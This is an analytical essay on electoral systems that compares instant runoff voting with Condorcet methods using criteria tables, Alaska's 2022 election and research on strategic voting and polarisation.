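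## Choosing between instant runoff and Condorcet methods

This table compares eight ranked methods on eight criteria. The hybrid is Smith-AV, which removes all candidates outside the Smith set and then runs an IRV count.

| Method | Elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Monotone | Independent of clones | Positive involvement | Participation | Reinforcement | Later-no-harm |
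|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda count | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| IRV | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimax | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
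| Condorcet-IRV hybrid | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The table's entries assume that no contest is tied. Holliday confirms the entries for the Borda count, minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle on Condorcet winners, Condorcet losers and positive involvement. The table omits Arrow's independence and removal independence because all eight methods fail both.

The hybrid fails positive involvement on these 100 ballots: 17 A>B>C, 19 A>C>B, 34 B>C>A and 30 C>A>B. A beats B by 66 to 34, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 64 to 36. There is no Condorcet winner, so the hybrid uses the IRV count, which eliminates C and elects A. If three more voters rank A>C>B, C beats B by 52 to 51 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so A loses because of three extra ballots that rank A first.

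### Why counting ticks misleads

Plurality, the Borda count and Split Cycle have the most ticks, with five each. But plurality elects R in the 100-voter profile, where 63 voters rank R last.

Some of the columns overlap. A method that meets participation always meets positive involvement, because a voter whose ballot makes their favourite lose would have done better by not voting. Reinforcement also implies positive involvement, as long as a lone voter's favourite wins. Plurality and the Borda count therefore get three ticks for closely related properties. Every Condorcet method must fail participation, reinforcement and later-no-harm.

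The score also depends on which columns the table includes. Split Cycle alone would have the highest score if the table left out participation and reinforcement. If the table added a column for resolvability, plurality and the Borda count would score higher than Split Cycle.

A "no" means only that the method fails the criterion on at least one profile. IRV missed the Condorcet winner in two of the 182 American races that Graham-Squire and McCune checked. The hybrid can fail monotonicity only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in two of the 538 American elections in *BallotRank*. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) object to lists of criteria because a list shows neither how much each criterion matters nor how often a failure would cause trouble. People also disagree about which criteria to include. Darlington, who favours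 minimax, dismisses eight criteria that minimax violates.

### Core support

The main argument for IRV's choice of winner is that the winner should have a core of voters who want them, not merely be acceptable to everybody. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a criterion. Two of its four authors work at FairVote.

Their criterion compares candidates in pairs, as Condorcet did, but leaves out some ballots. Suppose X finishes above Y. The comparison between them ignores any voter who prefers a third candidate to both, if that third candidate also finished above Y. In Alaska's August 2022 election, the comparisons are:

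| Contest | Ballots left out | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola against Palin | none | 91,266 to 86,026 |
| Peltola against Begich | Palin's first preferences | 75,799 to 53,810 |
| Palin against Begich | Peltola's first preferences | 58,973 to 53,810 |

Peltola wins both of her contests and Begich loses both of his. IRV is the only method that always meets this criterion. Because every other candidate finishes above the last-placed one, only first preferences count in the last-placed candidate's contests, so that candidate must have the fewest first preferences. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining candidates.

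Hyman and colleagues defend leaving out ballots on the grounds of freedom of association. Democrats normally have no vote in a Republican primary, so Hyman and colleagues see nothing wrong with a count in which Peltola's supporters have no say between Palin and Begich. They also think it reasonable for voters who oppose Donald Trump to choose a candidate without interference from his supporters. They accept that you can't tell from ballots alone whether this reasoning suits a particular election, because that depends on the political context.

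The analogy with a primary is weak here because this election chose a representative for the whole state, not a party's nominee. The 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had no say in the choice between Begich and Peltola, although one of those two was going to represent them if Palin lost. The count would have used their second choices if Palin had finished behind Begich, but she led him by 5,163 first preferences.

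Hyman and colleagues see IRV's monotonicity failures as a necessary result of this principle. If enough of Palin's supporters switch to Peltola, Palin drops to last place, and her remaining supporters get to choose between Peltola and Begich, with most choosing Begich.

A more practical concern is whether the public would accept the Condorcet winner. In a three-way race where IRV and a Condorcet method disagree, the Condorcet winner always has the fewest first preferences. McCune and colleagues expect some people to see this as a victory for the candidate with the fewest votes. They think that scepticism might fade as voters get used to the method, but that early elections could produce a backlash. Supporters of Condorcet methods can reply that first preferences depend heavily on who else is running. In the 100-voter profile, for example, C has 29 first preferences but would get 66 votes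 in a two-way race against L.

McCune and Graham-Squire also note that Alaskans elected Peltola again in November 2022, by a larger margin, which counts against the view that IRV chose the wrong winner in August. But the November ballots record opinion after Peltola had taken office, so they can't show whom a majority preferred in August.

### Ranking freely

IRV's supporters also value later-no-harm, because it lets them tell voters that ranking a second choice can never hurt their first, which isn't true under any Condorcet method.

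The promise has not led everyone to rank several candidates. Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and McCune and colleagues note that 36 percent did. This did not hurt those supporters under IRV, because Palin reached the final round and their second choices were never used. Under a Condorcet method, such ballots could have changed the result. If about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have become the Condorcet winner.

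McCune and colleagues suspect that under a Condorcet method, candidates would ask their supporters to rank fewer candidates. Peltola and Palin, for example, would each have had a reason to ask supporters to leave Begich unranked or rank him last, though nobody knows how many voters would comply with such requests.

### How often strategic voting could work

IRV's strongest advantage in the research literature is its resistance to strategic voting. Researchers usually test this by checking whether voters who all prefer another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely.

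Green-Armytage and colleagues applied this test to 54 voting methods in simulated three-candidate elections. Their largest data source was the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. They made an election from every set of three politicians in each of 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, which gave 126,637 elections. They also checked how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

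| Method | No group could change the result | Elected the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet-IRV hybrid | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black's method | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Borda count | 62.3% | 95.4% |

With three candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose the same winner as minimax. Apart from plurality, the methods differ far more in their resistance to strategic voting than in the quality of the winners they choose when voters rank candidates sincerely.

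IRV and the hybrid also did best with American survey data, under impartial anonymous culture, and in a model with eight political issues. In a model with a single left-right line, a Condorcet method that falls back on counting last-place rankings did better.

The hybrid's equal score follows partly from a proof by Green-Armytage and colleagues. Suppose IRV elects W and no group can change that. Then no majority prefers a rival Q to W, because those voters could elect Q by ranking Q first. Ties aside, W is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the hybrid elects W too. If voters who prefer Q to W change their ballots, the majority who prefer W to Q keep theirs, so W still beats Q and Q can't become the Condorcet winner. The hybrid could then elect Q only through its IRV count, but IRV would also elect Q on those ballots, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument works for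 any method under which a majority can always elect whomever it likes.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) compared the standard ranked methods in elections with 3 to 11 candidates. One set of ballots came from 2,243 elections built from Netflix users' film ratings, and another came from 162 political elections in FairVote's archive. Durand made several versions of each election by randomly breaking ties or filling in incomplete ballots.

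In the Netflix data, strategic voting could change IRV's result in fewer than 12 percent of elections, whatever the number of candidates. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method were more vulnerable than IRV, and their rates were within half a percentage point of one another in elections with at least five candidates. With more than three candidates, Black's method and the Borda count were even more vulnerable. All the methods were harder to manipulate in the political elections, but the order from least to most vulnerable was much the same.

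Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains IRV's resistance to strategic voting with a simple model. Each voter adopts one fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random, so the candidate at the top of the fixed ranking is the favourite. For most methods, strategic voting in a large electorate can almost always change the result when θ is below a certain threshold and almost never when θ is above it.

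Plurality with four candidates shows where a threshold comes from. The favourite gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/4 of first preferences, while a share (1 − θ)/2 of voters prefer any particular rival. If those voters all mark the rival, the rival wins when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/4,

which means when θ is below 1/5. For the Borda count with four candidates, the threshold is 2/5. It is 1/7 for minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, whatever the number of candidates. For IRV it is zero, so any advantage at all protects the favourite if the electorate is large enough.

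The reason is a stronger version of the one-third guarantee. Suppose W has more than an average share of first preferences in every possible field that includes W, meaning more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Durand calls W a "super Condorcet winner". If some voters try to elect Q instead, Q must still be in the race whenever W is at risk of elimination. The voters who rank W first among the remaining candidates all prefer W to Q, so they haven't changed their ballots. W therefore still has more than an average share and can't be last, so W reaches the final and beats Q. In Durand's model, the favourite has a share θ + (1 − θ)/k in any field of k candidates, which is always more than 1/k.

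These studies measure how often a group of voters could change the result, even if doing so would require perfect information and coordination. Green-Armytage and colleagues say that estimating how often voters would really do it is much harder. Some of these opportunities would also improve the result. In the 100-voter election, R's supporters can elect C, the Condorcet winner, by ranking C first, yet this counts against IRV.

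Candidates can act strategically too. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, studied how often losing candidates have a reason to enter or leave a race. They more often have a reason to withdraw under IRV than under the hybrid. In August 2022, for example, Palin could have kept Peltola out of Congress by withdrawing. Under a Condorcet method, no loser's withdrawal can change the result when there is a Condorcet winner.

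### Burying a rival

The main strategic threat to Condorcet methods is burying, in which voters insincerely rank their favourite's strongest rival below a candidate they like less. Suppose 45 voters rank the candidates A, B, C; 35 rank them B, A, C; and 20 rank them C, B, A. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20. If A's 45 supporters all change their ballots to A, C, B, the margins become:

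| Win | Sincere margin | After burying |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 10 | 10 |
| A over C | 60 | 60 |
| B over C | 60 | – |
| C over B | – | 30 |

The pairwise majorities now form a cycle, and A has the smallest loss. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle all elect A. IRV still eliminates C and elects B, as does the hybrid.

At least 36 of A's 45 supporters would have to take part, and they would risk electing C. If all 45 took part and 31 of B's supporters used the same tactic against A by voting B, C, A, then C would beat A by 51 to 49 and B by 65 to 35. C would win, although 80 of the 100 voters think C is the worst candidate.

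Burying doesn't always help under minimax. In the 100-voter profile, if all 34 of L's supporters moved C below R, minimax would elect R, their real last choice, because R's loss to L by 26 would be smaller than L's loss to C by 32. The hybrid would be more vulnerable to burying here. If at least 14 of them buried C, there would be no Condorcet winner, and the IRV count would elect L.

Green-Armytage and colleagues observe that the long-run effects of burying are poorly understood, because plurality, runoffs and IRV give voters no reason to do it. IRV's defenders can fairly say that a Condorcet method would expose elections to a new tactic, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary voters would use it.

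Foley answers a related worry about Total Vote Runoff, the IRV-style version of Baldwin's method, which is that voters could gain by ranking only their favorite. In one example, 39 percent of voters rank a hard-line Republican first, a traditional Republican second and a Democrat third. Another 21 percent rank the traditional Republican first and the hard-liner second, and 40 percent rank the Democrat first and the traditional Republican second. The traditional Republican is the Condorcet winner. If the hard-liner's supporters rank nobody else, the count eliminates the hard-liner and elects the Democrat, whom those voters like least. Foley shows that this tactic can't work for a group with less than 40 percent of first preferences, as long as the Democrat's supporters all rank the traditional Republican second.

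That protection doesn't cover burying. Suppose the same 39 percent rank the Democrat second and the traditional Republican last. The total votes are then 119 for the Democrat, 99 for the hard-liner and 82 for the traditional Republican, who is eliminated. The hard-liner then beats the Democrat 60 to 40. The tactic would backfire under minimax, which would elect the Democrat on those ballots.

### Majorities and broadly acceptable candidates

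Supporters of Condorcet methods argue that a losing candidate should not be able to overturn a majority's choice between two others. In Alaska, most voters who ranked Begich or Peltola preferred Begich, but Peltola won because Palin, who lost to both of them head to head, had more first preferences than Begich.

Supporters of either approach can cite a majority, since Peltola beat Palin in the final round. But a majority also preferred Begich to Peltola, and no majority preferred any rival to Begich. This argument for Condorcet methods does not help when there is a cycle, because a majority then prefers some other candidate to each possible winner.

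Condorcet methods also protect candidates whom most people find acceptable but few rank first. Foley argues that American elections often lack such candidates. In New Hampshire's 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate, Don Bolduc beat the more traditional Chuck Morse by 37 percent to 36, then lost the general election to the Democrat, Maggie Hassan, by 53.5 percent to 44.4. On the same day, the Republican governor, Chris Sununu, won by 57.0 percent to 41.5. Foley estimates that Morse would have won if he had attracted half of the voters who supported both Sununu and Hassan. Sununu was a sitting governor, so his result is only a rough guide to Morse's prospects, but the counting method used in a general election can't help a candidate who lost the primary.

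McCune and colleagues question whether a strong pull towards the centre would always be good. If every candidate held nearly the same position, voters would have little to choose between, and cycles might become more common. Third and fourth candidates might also see little point in running.

### Whether Condorcet methods elect moderates

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz argued in 2024 that Condorcet methods would reduce polarisation by electing candidates closer to the middle voter. Their simulations used answers to the Cooperative Election Study to place voters on a line. McCune and colleagues rebuilt the simulations to test whether the result held under more realistic voting.

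They used people's own descriptions of their politics, from very liberal to very conservative, to place 100,001 voters on a line of length 1 for each state and the District of Columbia. They then picked three or four voters at random to be the candidates, ran 100,000 elections for each state and measured how far the winner stood from the median voter. In one version, they spread centrists among the liberal and conservative camps to represent a polarised electorate. These are the averages for four candidates in that version:

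| Voters' behaviour | IRV | Condorcet | How much farther IRV winners stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks every candidate | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave off distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Voters also abstain and misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

Incomplete ballots account for most of the change. They affect Condorcet methods much more than instant runoff because centrists lose second-choice rankings from voters on both wings.

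In one set of Michigan simulations, the winners under IRV and the Condorcet method were about equally far from the median voter on average, but the two methods chose different candidates in about 35 percent of elections. IRV elected more centrists and mild liberals, and the Condorcet method elected more mild conservatives.

Other ranked methods often elected more moderate winners than either IRV or the Condorcet method. With four candidates, a polarised electorate and all three kinds of realistic behaviour, Bucklin voting had the most moderate winners in 29 states (counting the District of Columbia as a state), the Borda count in 21, IRV only in Vermont, and the Condorcet method in none.

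This weakens the case for Condorcet methods as a way to reduce polarisation, but it is a poor reason to adopt the Borda count. The simulated voters rank candidates sincerely, but the Borda count was much more open to strategic voting in the studies by Durand and by Green-Armytage and colleagues. The results also depend on why voters stop ranking, since Condorcet methods kept more of their advantage when voters stopped at random. Voters might rank more candidates if a Condorcet method gave them a reason to, although McCune and colleagues doubt it. They don't endorse any method, but they would like to see a government try a Condorcet method.

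### Explaining cycles to voters

IRV is easy to describe as a series of runoffs. Condorcet methods are just as easy to describe when one candidate beats every rival, but they also need a rule for cycles, and some of those rules are hard to explain. Holliday quotes the writer William Poundstone, who jokes that talk of beat-paths drives away people without Ph.D.s.

Holliday accepts that simplicity is essential in political elections and proposes electing the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, breaking any tie in favor of the candidate with the smallest loss. Officials wouldn't need a separate procedure for cycles and would rarely need the tie-break.

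IRV also needs explaining, though usually after the election. Officials using a Condorcet method might have to explain why a candidate with few first preferences won. In Alaska, officials using IRV could have been asked why Begich lost to someone he beat head to head, but the official round-by-round results didn't show that win.

### Proposals for four or five finalists

Current American proposals mostly build on Alaska's system, in which all candidates run in one primary and the top four advance to a ranked general election. Some reformers want five finalists. A small field makes Condorcet methods easier to use, because four candidates have only six head-to-head contests and five have ten.

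Foley and Maskin proposed Total Vote Runoff as a change to Alaska's count. Voters would fill in the same ballots, and officials would still eliminate one candidate at a time, but by total votes instead of first preferences. If a voter leaves several candidates off, those candidates share the votes for the remaining places equally. Foley concedes that comparing every pair directly would be a more straightforward way to find the majority's choice, but prefers a count that resembles the one Alaskans already know. However, Total Vote Runoff, like Baldwin's method, isn't monotone when there is a cycle.

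Holliday's rule has no elimination rounds. With four finalists and no ties, the six head-to-head contests produce six losses. Two losses each would make eight, so at least one finalist has at most one loss. The candidates with the most wins therefore have at most one loss each, which makes their losses simple to compare.

Five finalists can have two losses each, so the tie-break must specify which loss to compare. An earlier version of Holliday's rule compared each tied candidate's worst loss, as minimax does. The 2025 version compares their smallest losses. Suppose two candidates tie for the most wins, one with losses by 2 and 50 votes and the other with losses by 10 and 12. The second candidate is elected under the earlier version. The first is elected under the 2025 version, because they need the smallest change in votes to gain another win. Holliday proves that the 2025 version is the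 only one that satisfies a particular list of conditions, including immunity to spoilers. Someone who thinks a 50-vote loss should count against a candidate could reasonably prefer the earlier version.

A city or state that already uses IRV could adopt either proposal without changing its ballots. No government appears to use a Condorcet method for public elections today, so the evidence about how these methods would work comes from simulations, surveys and ballots cast under other rules. McCune and colleagues (2026) say we probably can't know how candidates, parties and voters would respond until somebody tries one.
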